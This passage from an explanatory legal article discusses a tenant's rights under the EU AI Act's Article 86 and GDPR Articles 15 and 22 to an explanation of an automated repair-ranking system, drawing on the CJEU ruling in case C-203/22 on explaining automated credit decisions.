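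It is unclear when this right begins. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the date as 2 August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date didn't change for provisions without their own dates. On that reading, the tenant already has the right. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so the housing office could argue that Article 86 applies to no systems until December 2027.

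The tenant may be able to rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, instead of Article 86. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions of this kind, it also gives them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

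The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions in which people take part. The ranking may fall outside the article if an official reviews the list each morning and regularly changes it, but the tenant has a much stronger case if the official approves it unread. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, the ranking might qualify even if the contractors make the final schedule, provided they follow the list closely. Article 86 has no such limit and covers any decision based on a high-risk system's output. A log of how often officials change the ranking would therefore help a court decide which right applies.

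Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, suggests that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, telling the tenant that "an AI system assessed your request" would be useless. She would need to know that version 8.1 ignored the minimum rank.

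A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR lets a person demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

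The housing office could follow this suggestion by rerunning the ranking and writing to the tenant that her request was number 212 on the list, but would have been number 9 if the software had applied the minimum rank for access faults. She could use this in a complaint without understanding the formula. The hash of the formula and an inclusion proof would explain nothing to her, but a tribunal could use both to check that the rerun used the right version.

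The court also dealt with trade secrets, which matter here because the cost of delay may depend on contractors' confidential prices. An organisation can't refuse to give an explanation just by claiming the information is secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The finance office could meet such a demand by opening only the relevant price fields from its log.

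The explanation doesn't repair the lift or compensate her. Singh and colleagues note that GDPR breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the regulation lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies, and any fine would go to the state. A claim for the five weeks she spent in her flat would more likely rest on housing or disability law. An Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The office should therefore send its letter while the tenant still has time to bring a claim.
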